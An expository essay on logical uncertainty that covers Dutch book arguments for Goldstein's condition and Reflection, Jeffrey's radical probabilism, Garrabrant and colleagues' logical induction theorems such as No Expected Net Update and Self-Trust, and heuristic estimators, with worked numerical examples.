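The usual argument for Goldstein's condition, which does not come from a rule about evidence, is a Dutch book. Consider again the person who has credence 0.5 in H but expects to have credence 0.7 tomorrow. Today a bookmaker buys from them, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. The bookmaker also sells them, for 0.70, a ticket that pays whatever their credence in H turns out to be tomorrow. The person considers both prices fair, but the two trades put the bookmaker 0.20 ahead.

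Tomorrow the bookmaker pays out on the credence ticket and sells the H ticket back at that day's credence. These two amounts are equal, so they cancel. If the person thought that 0.9 and 0.5 were the two possible values, each with a chance of one half, the bookmaker's accounts look like this:

| Credence tomorrow | Today's two trades | Payment on the credence ticket | Sale of the H ticket | Bookmaker's gain |
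| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.90 | +0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0.20 |

If the expected credence is lower than the present one, the bookmaker makes the same trades in reverse.

The argument does not depend on whether H is true, because the bookmaker holds no ticket on H by tomorrow night. It therefore works equally well for a conjecture that nobody will ever prove or refute. The bookmaker needs to see only the two prices that the reasoner accepts today, and does not have to reason better about H or predict how the reasoner's credence will change. Demski points out that a ticket on H and a ticket on tomorrow's credence in H will be worth the same to the reasoner tomorrow, so it makes no sense to price them differently now.

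The argument assumes that the reasoner treats its credences as fair prices for small bets and will still be willing to trade tomorrow. It also assumes that somebody can find out what the reasoner's credence is tomorrow, because otherwise the credence ticket cannot pay. *Reflection and conditionalization* (van Fraassen, 2023) comments on work by the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who examines how Reflection and the Dutch book arguments fare when reasoners are less transparent to themselves than the standard versions assume.

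The most important assumption for a bounded reasoner is that it has a price for the credence ticket. In the factor search, the reasoner whose credences do not fit together has no price for that ticket until it does its one multiplication, so until then the bookmaker has only one price to use. Once the reasoner has multiplied and accepted the result as a price, it can no longer defend its present credence by saying that the comparison was too much work.

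Van Fraassen's Dutch book is slightly more elaborate and can exploit a reasoner that violates Reflection while satisfying Goldstein's condition. The reasoner that gets carried away is an example, since its expected change is zero. The bookmaker agrees to buy a ticket on H from it for 0.70, with the deal called off unless tomorrow's credence is 0.9. The bookmaker also makes an even side bet of 0.10 that tomorrow's credence will be something else. If the credence is 0.9, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 0.90, gaining 0.20, and loses 0.10 on the side bet. If it is 0.1, the ticket deal is off and the bookmaker wins the 0.10. The profit is 0.10 either way.

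### Jeffrey's radical probabilism

Goldstein's condition leaves open how a reasoner gets from one credence to the next. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought Bayes' rule was too narrow because it applies only when the reasoner becomes certain of some observation. Someone who glimpses a cloth in poor light may become 80% sure that it is red without becoming certain of anything that would explain the figure. Jeffrey used the name "radical probabilism" for his view that probabilities need not rest on certainties.

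For the cloth, Jeffrey offered a generalisation of Bayes' rule. If the reasoner's credence in A moves to q, its new credence in any other claim B is

P_new(B) = q × P(B | A) + (1 − q) × P(B | not-A)

Suppose the reasoner gave a 0.5 chance that the cloth came from a certain shop if it is red, and a 0.25 chance if it isn't. After the glimpse, its credence that the cloth came from the shop is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. Setting q to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

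This change is rigid, meaning that the glimpse changes the credence that the cloth is red but not the two conditional credences, 0.5 and 0.25. In what Demski calls a fluid change, the conditional credences can change too, and the reasoner may end up with almost any new credences, except that it cannot raise the probability of a claim to which it had given probability 0. Demski illustrates the difference with two surprises. You may be able to say now that if a UFO landed in your yard, you would conclude that you were hallucinating. But if someone showed you a convincing proof that P = NP (that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check), you might have no idea what you would conclude until you had thought about it.

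Jeffrey could allow fluid changes because the betting argument for Bayes' rule covers only a reasoner that knows how it will update. Let E be the news that a computer search has found no counterexample to a conjecture H, and suppose P(E) = 0.5 and P(H | E) = 0.6. If the reasoner is bound to move to 0.8 on hearing E, a bookmaker who knows this can reuse van Fraassen's three trades, with E in place of "tomorrow's credence is 0.9". The bookmaker buys H at 0.60 on condition that E is true, sells it back at 0.80 if E is true, and makes a side bet against E to cover the case where it is false, for a profit of 0.10 whatever happens. If instead nobody can predict how the reasoner will respond to E, and 0.8 and 0.4 seem equally likely, a bookmaker who bought at 0.60 would be taking an ordinary gamble, gaining 0.20 in one case and losing 0.20 in the other.

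The average of 0.8 and 0.4 is 0.6, and it has to be. If the reasoner expected to be at 0.7 on average after hearing E, the bookmaker could trade credence tickets on condition that E is true. So Demski gives up Bayes' rule as a formula for each single change but keeps it on average:

E₀[c₁ | E] = P₀(H | E)

Demski does not prove this equation and suspects that it needs further conditions. The Dutch book argument supports Goldstein's condition, which fixes the average future belief without mentioning E. Demski considers Goldstein's condition more important for a radical probabilist, whose individual changes in belief are so loosely constrained, than for an ordinary Bayesian, whose updating rule already implies it.

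Jeffrey did not have logical uncertainty in mind, and Demski is amazed that anyone reached the view without it. Jeffrey's cloth example on its own is a weak reason to adopt the view, because a Bayesian can reply that a well-designed machine would record its camera's exact output and update on that. The Bayesian's second reply seems stronger: a machine changes its credences by some rule that its designer can read, so the changes are predictable and should be rigid.

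That reply wrongly assumes that knowing a rule means knowing its results. A designer may have read every line of a theorem-proving program and still have to run it to learn whether it will come to believe the conjecture. The program is in the same position, even if it can read its own code. So a bounded reasoner's changes in belief can be fluid even when they are completely determined. I think this is the best reason to take Jeffrey's view seriously as a theory of thinking.

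A defender of the view that a computation is one more observation can redescribe any fluid change as a Bayesian one. A mathematician who thinks for an hour and moves from 0.5 to 0.6 has changed exactly as if they had seen evidence that was 1.5 times as likely if H is true as if it is false. Demski accepts this, and Jeffrey and the computer scientist Judea Pearl both worked with such "virtual evidence". But the redescription does not help anyone decide what their new credence should be. With an ordinary observation, the reasoner has the likelihoods first and works out its new credence from them, whereas here we calculate the 1.5 after the mathematician has arrived at 0.6.

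A reasoner can also expect zero change at every step and still never settle on a belief. Demski imagines one that is certain a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time and gives each possibility 0.5, when the coin is actually fair. After one head, its credence in the 2/3 bias is 2/3. By its own beliefs, another head has probability 5/9 and would raise that credence to 4/5, while a tail would lower it to 1/2. Its expected next credence is 5/9 × 4/5 + 4/9 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as its current one. But with a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails draw level infinitely often, so the credence keeps returning to 1/2 and moving away again. Demski therefore also requires credences to settle down eventually, since a bookmaker could keep buying bets at the bottom of the swings and selling them at the top.

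### Drugs, forgetting and self-doubt

Goldstein's condition covers every change of credence, including some that nobody would want to adopt in advance. In an example from David Christensen, which Briggs retells, the drug LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you are certain you will have taken it by tomorrow. Your expected future credence is 0.99, so both conditions require you to be 99% confident now, which is absurd. The bookmaker's trades still make you lose money, though. You sell the flying ticket for next to nothing, pay 0.99 for the credence ticket, and buy the flying ticket back tomorrow for 0.99.

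Forgetting causes the same problem without any drug. In William Talbott's example, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and are practically certain of it, but you know that you will later forget and rely only on how often you have spaghetti, which is one night in ten. You should not lower your credence to 0.1 while you are still eating. Frank Arntzenius gives an example in which you forget nothing. A coin toss sends you to Shangri-la through the mountains, and you know that if it had sent you by sea, your hosts would have replaced your memories with false ones of the mountains. Once you arrive, your memories are accurate but you can no longer trust them, so your credence that you came through the mountains falls from 1 to 1/2. Someone who has checked a long proof line by line, and knows that next month they will only vaguely remember doing so, can likewise expect to become less confident for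 no good mathematical reason.

Van Fraassen (1995) replied that most of the critics' cases resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be in his right mind when he heard the Sirens. Van Fraassen also defended a more general principle without using Dutch books. Demski similarly argues that a radical probabilist trusts the next output of a reasoning process it respects, and that a pill that scrambles its credences interrupts that process. Demski concedes that this interpretation does not follow from the axioms, and that people cannot specify exactly which changes continue their own reasoning and which disrupt it.

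The sure loss still needs explaining. Christensen concluded that one person's credences at different times need not fit together any more than two people's do. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or draw inferences if it were true, and instead distinguishes two faults that a Dutch book can expose. One is incoherence, such as believing both A and not-A, which cannot both be true. The other is self-doubt, such as believing that some of one's own beliefs contradict each other, which may well be true.

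To tell the two apart, Briggs holds the bets fixed and asks how they would have turned out in other possible worlds, including worlds where the reasoner has different credences. If the bets exploit a failure of additivity, the reasoner loses money in every one of these worlds. Now suppose the reasoner that gets carried away will actually have a credence of 0.1 tomorrow. The bookmaker wins the side bet, calls off the purchase and never makes the third trade. In a world where the credence had been 0.9 and H was false, the same two bets would have cost the bookmaker 0.80. So the reasoner's loss reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. On Briggs's account, self-doubt is often the right attitude, for example if somebody is about to force-feed you LSQ.

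Briggs then proves a restricted principle. Given some idealising assumptions, Reflection holds for anyone who is certain that they will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. For everyone else there is a correction term:

P₀(H | c₁ = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Dᵣ is the amount by which the reasoner expects a future credence of r to exceed what its evidence supports. Suppose you are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed and would otherwise guess, and you know that he will talk you into complete certainty. On the supposition that you will become certain of heads, your credence today should be 0.95, because half of the guesses are right. The correction is 0.05. Averaging the equation over all values of r gives

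P₀(H) = E₀[c₁] − E₀[D]

so a reasoner may expect its credence to rise by exactly as much as it expects to overshoot. The equation is a consequence of the probability axioms and cannot reveal how large the overshoot will be.

Neither of Briggs's conditions fits a reasoner that is only going to think. The proof assumes the standard probability axioms, which already give every logical truth probability 1, and it covers changes in belief that come from learning something new about the world. For thinking, the natural substitute for "true evidence, properly used" is sound reasoning, properly weighed. Whether a bounded reasoner should satisfy Goldstein's condition then depends on whether it has grounds to expect its reasoning to be sound and properly weighed.

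### Whether to trust an evening's thinking

A reasoner's present belief often does equal its expected future belief. People who recheck a sum know from experience that they usually remove more mistakes than they introduce. Even a reasoner that doubts its future judgement may have no idea in which direction it will err. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe a "Rational Joe" who expects to misjudge his evidence now and then but thinks himself as likely to overrate it as to underrate it, so his expected change is zero. Briggs remarks that the equality in such a case is something of a coincidence, since it comes from a lack of information about the errors and not from confidence in one's judgement. Many bounded reasoners are probably like Joe before they look at their record of past errors.

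Fatigue can make your expected future belief differ from your present one, because a tired person checking a proof overlooks real flaws more often than they imagine false ones. Suppose you give a proof a 0.5 chance of being correct. When alert you would catch an existing flaw 80% of the time, but tonight you will catch it only 40% of the time, and you will be too tired to allow for that. The chance that you find nothing is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If you find nothing, you will update as if you had been alert, and your credence will rise to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. If you find a flaw, it will drop to 0. Your expected credence after the check is therefore 0.8 × (0.5 / 0.6), or about 0.67, which is higher than your present 0.5.

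You should not raise your credence to 0.67 now. Finding no error while tired supports a credence of only 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, so you will overshoot by about 0.21 with probability 0.8, which accounts for the whole expected rise of 0.17. If you could ensure that you remembered how tired you were, there would be no expected rise, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Checking the proof in the morning would also prevent the expected rise.

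Motivated reasoning is harder to identify, because some behaviour that looks biased does not change the reasoner's expected credence. A researcher who wants a conjecture to be true may decide to stop working as soon as their credence reaches 0.9. If they weigh each argument correctly, this does not raise their expected credence. If they start at 0.45 and continue until they reach either 0.9 or 0, they reach 0.9 only half the time. Looking only for favourable arguments does not raise it either, provided that they count an unsuccessful search as evidence against the conjecture. The bias comes from weighing arguments badly, for example by accepting a favourable argument at once but scrutinising an unfavourable one until they find a reason to reject it.

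When a reasoner with credence 0.5 expects to be at 0.7 after more thought, its present credence may be too low or its future credence may be too high. The Dutch book argument does not show which. The reasoner can find out by asking what its credence would be now if it learned that further thinking would leave it at 0.7. If the answer is 0.7, it trusts the thinking and should raise its credence now. If the answer is still 0.5, it regards the thinking much as it would regard a dose of the drug LSQ.

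Distrust of one's later beliefs is an easy excuse for departing from this view, however, and one of the cases in Briggs's paper shows where it doesn't apply. Luc Bovens imagines a scientist at a small-town university who believes they have made a breakthrough, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects the later evidence to be true and expects to respond to it properly, they should lower their credence now rather than wait for the evidence to arrive. The same goes for a mathematician who is 90% sure of a new proof, although seven of their last ten proofs failed on careful rereading. If this proof is like the others and they trust the rereading, their credence should be about 0.3 before they start. A colleague with the same record who has never counted the failures, or asked where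 rereading will leave them, can stay at 0.9 without a sure loss, because they have not set a second betting price that a bookmaker could trade against the first.

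## The view that only cheaply exploitable drift must vanish

The mathematician who has never counted their failed proofs keeps the bookmaker from exploiting them by doing less work. This standard seems too lenient, because the count would take a minute. But a rule that demanded every count and comparison would again require logical omniscience. The philosopher Ellery Eells made a similar complaint about Dutch books in 1990, that in the standard version a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

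Garrabrant and colleagues fault a reasoner only if a bookmaker using a fast program can keep winning without limit while risking a limited sum. They call a reasoner that meets this standard a logical inductor. Its credences may drift in ways that only an enormous calculation would reveal. They may also drift in obvious ways for a while, but a fast program can't keep making the same easy profit from them forever.

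### Credences as prices

A program that acts only on what it can prove within a time limit has to treat all other statements as simply unproved. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign them something like probabilities.

The setting is a market that opens every day, forever, and has a share for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share is worth 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which it will both buy and sell that share. A slow "deductive process" publishes a growing list of theorems. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner sees the list, but to be useful,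 its prices must be informative about sentences the list has not yet settled.

A trader is a program that places orders based on the date and all prices so far, including today's. It is efficient if the time it needs to write its orders for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. An efficient trader can therefore run for longer on later days, but not exponentially longer. Polynomial time was chosen partly for convenience, since a stricter limit on traders would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

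Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. They consider every way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with the theorems published so far and respects "and", "or" and "not", and work out what the holdings would be worth under each. A trader exploits the market if these values, over time, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market.

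Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day t, the trader exploits the market, because it has risked at most 0.5t and gains 0.5 every day from then on. A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at 0.20 and 10 of ψ at 0.30, for a total of 5, and the list later includes "φ or ψ". At least one of the two is then true in every remaining case, so the shares are worth at least 10.

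### How the reasoner finds such prices

The traders react to today's prices, so the reasoner has to choose prices that allow for the reaction. This is possible because trading rules must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in price can't cause a jump in the orders. Suppose a trader buys 0.6 − p shares of φ at price p, and sells when that number is negative. It makes no trade at a price of 0.6. If a second trader with half the weight orders ½ × (0.3 − p) shares, the price should be 0.5, where the first trader buys 0.1 of a share and the second sells 0.1.

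Prices for many sentences at once can be adjusted by a continuous rule that raises each price where the traders want to buy on balance and lowers it where they want to sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices the traders, on balance, buy only at 1 and sell only at 0, which can't make money. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the traders' combined gain is at most 1/2ⁿ on day n, so their total gain never exceeds 1.

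The algorithm builds this combined trader from a list of all the efficient traders. It limits each one to various budgets and gives the kth trader with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). If any single trader could win without limit, the combined trader would too, because the other members can lose at most 2 in total. But the combined trader never gains as much as 1, so no single trader can win without limit.

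### No Expected Net Update

The criterion allows any finite loss, so it doesn't determine the price of any single sentence on any single day. The theorems that follow from it concern the price of φₙ on day n, where φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on is an infinite sequence of sentences. A sequence is efficiently computable if a fast program can write down φₙ, even if it is hard to decide whether φₙ is true. For example, suppose φₙ is "the 2ⁿth binary digit of pi is a 1". This sentence is easy to write down, but every known way to decide whether it is true takes an amount of work that grows roughly like 2ⁿ.

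The theorem about drift compares the price on day n with the price on a later day m = f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues call f a deferral function if f(n) is always greater than n and a program can compute it in time polynomial in f(n). Examples are n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ. The time limit ensures that, when day m arrives, a fast program can recognise it as the day for checking φₙ.

The later price Pₘ(φₙ) is a definite number that the reasoner's own algorithm will produce. The reasoner is unsure of it only because it hasn't yet run the algorithm that far. To define an expectation for such a quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues use the present prices of sentences about it:

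Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")]

On day 4, for example, the sentences are "X > 0", "X > 0.25", "X > 0.5" and "X > 0.75". If their prices are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the expectation is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. On later days, the thresholds are closer together.

The theorem, called No Expected Net Update, says that for every efficiently computable sequence of sentences and every deferral function f,

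Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)"), where m = f(n)

The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows, so the reasoner's credence comes to match its expectation of its later credence. This is Goldstein's condition with "equals" weakened to "equals in the long run". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same authors, explains it as not expecting one's future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction. In the pi example, if no efficient method predicts the digits, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 0.5. The reasoner's expectation of the price on a later day, when it will have worked out the digit, is also 0.5, because it considers prices of 1 and 0 equally likely.

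### The trader who buys before an expected rise

Suppose the theorem failed, and on infinitely many days n the price of φₙ was 0.5 while its expected price on a later day m was 0.7. A trader could then make the same pair of trades as the bookmaker who punishes violations of Goldstein's condition, buying a share of φₙ for 0.5 and selling a ticket on its day-m price for 0.7. The ticket is a bundle of small shares in the sentences "the later price is above 0", "the later price is above 1/n" and so on. Closing both trades on day m leaves the trader with about 0.2.

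To exploit the market, the trader has to keep winning 0.2 forever with limited risk. Until day m it could be down by 0.8 on paper, since φₙ might be false while the ticket pays 1. If it opened a new pair of trades at every opportunity and the later days were far off, its possible losses could grow without limit. It can avoid this by holding one pair at a time, closing it on day m, and waiting for the next day with a large enough gap. Its gains still have no upper limit, so the market fails the criterion.

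The proof in the paper's appendix reaches the same conclusion from two earlier results. The first is that the reasoner knows its own present prices, so on day m a share of φₙ and a ticket on that day's price have nearly equal value. The second is Preemptive Learning, which is roughly the theorem that a logical inductor doesn't put off a correction it is always going to make. If, for every large n, the nth item in an efficiently computable sequence reaches a price of at least p on day n or later, then its price on day n itself can't keep falling noticeably below p. In this proof, the nth item is a share of φₙ minus the ticket. Its value on day m is close to 0, so its price on day n can't keep falling noticeably below 0. The mirror image of the theorem implies that the price can't keep rising noticeably above 0 either. The share and the ticket must therefore have nearly equal prices on day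 n, which is the No Expected Net Update theorem.

A similar trader ensures that the credence in any single sentence converges. It buys when the price is below p − ε and sells when it is above p + ε, so each full swing earns it at least 2ε. It too must limit its risk. If it bought 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after, its losses could be unlimited, so Garrabrant and colleagues never let it hold more than one share. Demski had to add convergence to Goldstein's condition separately, whereas here it follows from the same criterion.

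### Whether the forecast itself is any good

The No Expected Net Update principle compares the reasoner's credence with its own forecast of that credence, and both could be wrong in the same direction. For example, a reasoner might put the share of primes among certain numbers at 0.1 when it is 0.05. A trader can then profit by repeatedly selling it shares in "this number is prime" for 0.1 each.

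Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the reasoner's average error tends to zero if a fast program can find out how earlier cases turned out before the reasoner has to assign a probability to the next one. So a logical inductor with such feedback eventually corrects this kind of bias too.

The guarantee is weaker without feedback. Imagine sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on one digit of pi that is very hard to compute. A reasoner who can't work out the digits should give each sentence a credence of 0.5. If a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, the reasoner's credences will have been far too low on average, and after a larger false block they will have been far too high. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the average error comes back close to zero infinitely often. A long run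 of errors on one side is therefore not enough to show a fault, because one unpredictable fact may explain the whole run.

### Trusting the later credence

The reasoner who gets carried away by its own arguments satisfies Goldstein's condition but not Reflection. Two further theorems rule this out in the long run.

No Expected Net Update under Conditionals allows the comparison to cover only selected cases. Let Xₙ be an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, and let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m. Then

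Eₙ("Xₙ × wₘ") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ")

If the weight is 1 when the later price is high and 0 when it is low, the equation covers only the futures in which the reasoner becomes confident. Over those futures also, the reasoner's current expectation of X matches what it now expects its later expectation of X to be.

Self-Trust applies this to credences. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and let wₘ indicate whether the later credence Pₘ(φₙ) is above some level pₙ. Then

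Eₙ("1(φₙ) × wₘ") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("wₘ")

where ≳ means that the left side can fall short only by an amount that shrinks to zero. Dividing by the expected weight gives the rough version: "given that I will later believe φ to a degree above p, I now believe it to about degree p or more".

The reasoner who gets carried away fails this test at p = 0.8. It gives a chance of 0.5 to ending above that level, at 0.9, and its present credence conditional on doing so is 0.7. The left side of Self-Trust is therefore 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, so the inequality fails by 0.05. The reasoner violates the conditional theorem by more, because that theorem compares 0.35 with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The difference of 0.10 is the amount that van Fraassen's bookmaker won from this reasoner. A logical inductor may show this pattern for a while but can't sustain it over an efficiently computable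 sequence.

The weight in Self-Trust is 0 for later credences up to p, then rises linearly to 1 over a small interval. With p = 0.8 and an interval of 0.01, a later credence of 0.805 has weight 0.5. If the weight instead jumped from 0 to 1 at p, the theorem would be false for sentences about their own future credence. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* describes the gradual rise as giving the reasoner limited-precision access to its later beliefs.

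Self-Trust assumes that the later prices come from the same endless sequence, which meets the criterion throughout, so it doesn't imply that a tired person should trust what they will think at midnight. One dose of the drug LSQ wouldn't contradict it either. A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days in any way we like, and one dose would disturb the prices on only a few days.

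### How long the drift can last

We can use this freedom to build a logical inductor with an obvious upward drift. On day n of the first billion days, its credence in every theorem of some easily recognised kind is n divided by a billion. A trader can make a great deal of money from this drift, but only a finite amount, and after the billionth day the prices can follow the proper algorithm.

The theorem also doesn't help with a single conjecture. If the sequence is the same sentence repeated every day, the expected change in credence eventually shrinks to zero. But the credence settles down anyway, and nothing follows about whether a reasoner should expect its credence in the twin prime conjecture to rise tomorrow.

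Even for a sequence of new sentences, the theorem gives no date by which the expected drift will be small. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor learns patterns "in a timely manner", but they define this to mean only that, for every margin of error, the prices stay within it after some day. That day can be arbitrarily late and may differ between sequences.

They prove that no program can tell us, for every theorem, how long its price will take to get close to 1. Suppose a program could name, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then take any sentence and search for a proof while also checking smaller and smaller margins for a day after the named one on which the price falls outside the margin. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere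 below 1 (another consequence of the criterion), so the second search succeeds. Either way we would learn whether the sentence is a theorem, and no program can do that for every sentence of arithmetic.

The construction does limit how far ahead any one trader can get. The combined trader gains less than 1, and its other members lose at most 2, so the kth trader with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3 × 2^(k+b). For the hundredth trader with a budget of 1, that limit is about 7.6 × 10³⁰, enough for about 4 × 10³¹ gains of 0.2. This limits how often the trader can profit from a drift, but not how long that takes. If trades opened on day n close on day 2ⁿ, a pair opened on day 10 closes on day 1,024, and a pair opened on day 1,024 closes on day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits.

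Some patterns in how the reasoner's beliefs change can last forever. The criterion doesn't cover traders that need exponential time, so a predictor with more computation may always be able to foresee changes that the reasoner can't.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "a theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account of how to manage logical uncertainty", and describe its running time as abysmal. It also can't focus its effort on a particular question that someone cares about. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that logical inductors avoid a mistake of earlier models, which tend to treat the output of a deterministic computation as if it were random, but that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

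*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) suggests that a better algorithm would not remove the whole problem. The paper studies probabilities over arithmetical sentences that give every theorem probability 1 and add up correctly. It proves that the most a procedure can do is approach the right number in the limit. No procedure can always approach it from below, or always from above, so the output at any given step may be far off in either direction. Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how fast their estimates improve. Without that knowledge, Mercier and colleagues say, a near miss is no better than a large one.

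Their argument applies to the credences that a logical inductor approaches, which are of this kind, although it isn't about logical induction. A defender could correctly answer that No Expected Net Update describes the price on day n, which the reasoner can compute on that day, rather than the unreachable limit. But the reasoner still can't tell whether n is large enough for the theorem's approximation to be close.

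Garrabrant and colleagues defend their approach by comparing it with Solomonoff's theory of prediction. That theory describes an ideal predictor that no computer can run, yet its basic method of consulting many experts and giving more weight to the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. They hope for something similar from their own work.

Someone can use the idea behind the criterion to check whether their changes of mind are a problem, by asking what a simple betting rule would have earned from their record. For the mathematician whose last ten proofs included seven failures, the simple rule "bet against each new proof" would have earned 6 over those ten bets at a credence of 0.9 per proof. But no finite record can show that someone violates the criterion itself.

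### From credences to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach to a reasoner that makes decisions. The agent faces an endless series of choices. Each time, it picks an option, estimates the reward and then receives the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. Hypotheses replace the traders. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a reward.

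First, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must repeatedly try what the hypothesis recommends. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards from those trials fall short of the predictions by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose that on day t the agent chooses between the 2ᵗth binary digit of pi and a known payment x. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. Because this promise is always accurate, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this recommendation earns 0.5 on average, so the estimate must also eventually be at least 0.49. Similar hypotheses that promise values closer to 0.5 raise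 this lower bound as close to 0.5 as you like. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn what it estimates, which it can do only by learning to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues' condition on estimates is one-sided, since it lets the agent keep receiving more than it estimated as long as no hypothesis it considers can promise the surplus and deliver it. No Expected Net Update, by contrast, excludes an expected rise as much as an expected fall. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could strengthen their conditions to get coherence properties like those of a logical inductor.

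A sharper result concerns running time. To handle every hypothesis that runs within a given time limit, an agent needs only slightly more time than that limit, and except in trivial cases it can't manage with less. It does this by holding an auction for each decision, in which hypotheses bid their promises using wealth earned from their earlier advice.

The guarantees still hold only in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable. They say no theory can specify how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or at what odds to bet with a colleague on Goldbach's conjecture. Their agent must eventually bet at even odds on distant binary digits of pi, but it need not do so at first.

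## The view that estimates should be unpredictable given the arguments considered so far

A logical inductor's guarantees concern the long run, so they have little bearing on a single estimate made in an afternoon. On a fourth view, an estimate should be judged by the arguments the person has considered so far. If those arguments already show that the next one will raise the estimate on average, the estimate is too low. The person has made no mistake if only an argument they haven't yet considered would show this.

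Mathematicians often make good estimates of quantities they can prove very little about. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, take N to be one billion and ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N. By the prime number theorem, roughly one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, so they estimate 1,000 and are quite confident that the answer lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving even those loose bounds might require checking the numbers directly, which no computer could finish.

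### An algorithm that weighs arguments

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could estimate in this way. Their heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that receives a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs an estimate of Y, which the 2024 paper writes as G(Y | Π). The arguments need not be proofs. A heuristic estimator doesn't search for arguments, just as a proof checker doesn't search for proofs, so its estimate is only as sophisticated as the arguments it receives.

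The guiding idea is that the estimator should treat two parts of an expression as unrelated until an argument points out a connection. Formally, it must also satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity means that the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs means that once the arguments include a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y can't be negative. The estimator can meet these requirements without being logically omniscient. For example, it has to output 2 for the constant 2, but it need not output 4 for "2 × 2" before it has seen an argument.

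*Formalizing the presumption of independence* includes a deliberately bad estimator, which outputs the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. A sensible estimate of A × B is 1/4. The bad estimator outputs 1/2, because the only proven bounds are 0 and 1. It also outputs 1/2 for A × (1 − B), (1 − A) × B and (1 − A) × (1 − B). Exactly one of the four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2.

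### Twenty square roots

Christiano and colleagues' running example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before computing any of these digits, a reasoner has no grounds to favour one value over another. The average of 0 to 9 is 4.5, so the first estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90.

The sixth digit of √101 is 5. Learning this replaces one 4.5 with a 5 and leaves the other nineteen terms unchanged, so the estimate becomes 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings it back to 90. The two after that are 1 and 9, which take it to 86.5 and then 91. After sixteen digits the estimate is 90 again, but the last four digits are 3, 0, 2 and 1, so the final answer is 78.

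A fall from 90 to 78 is not evidence that the first estimate was biased, because a miss of 12 is quite ordinary for a sum of twenty random digits. A digit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has a variance of 8.25, so the sum of twenty independent digits has a standard deviation of √(20 × 8.25), or about 12.8.

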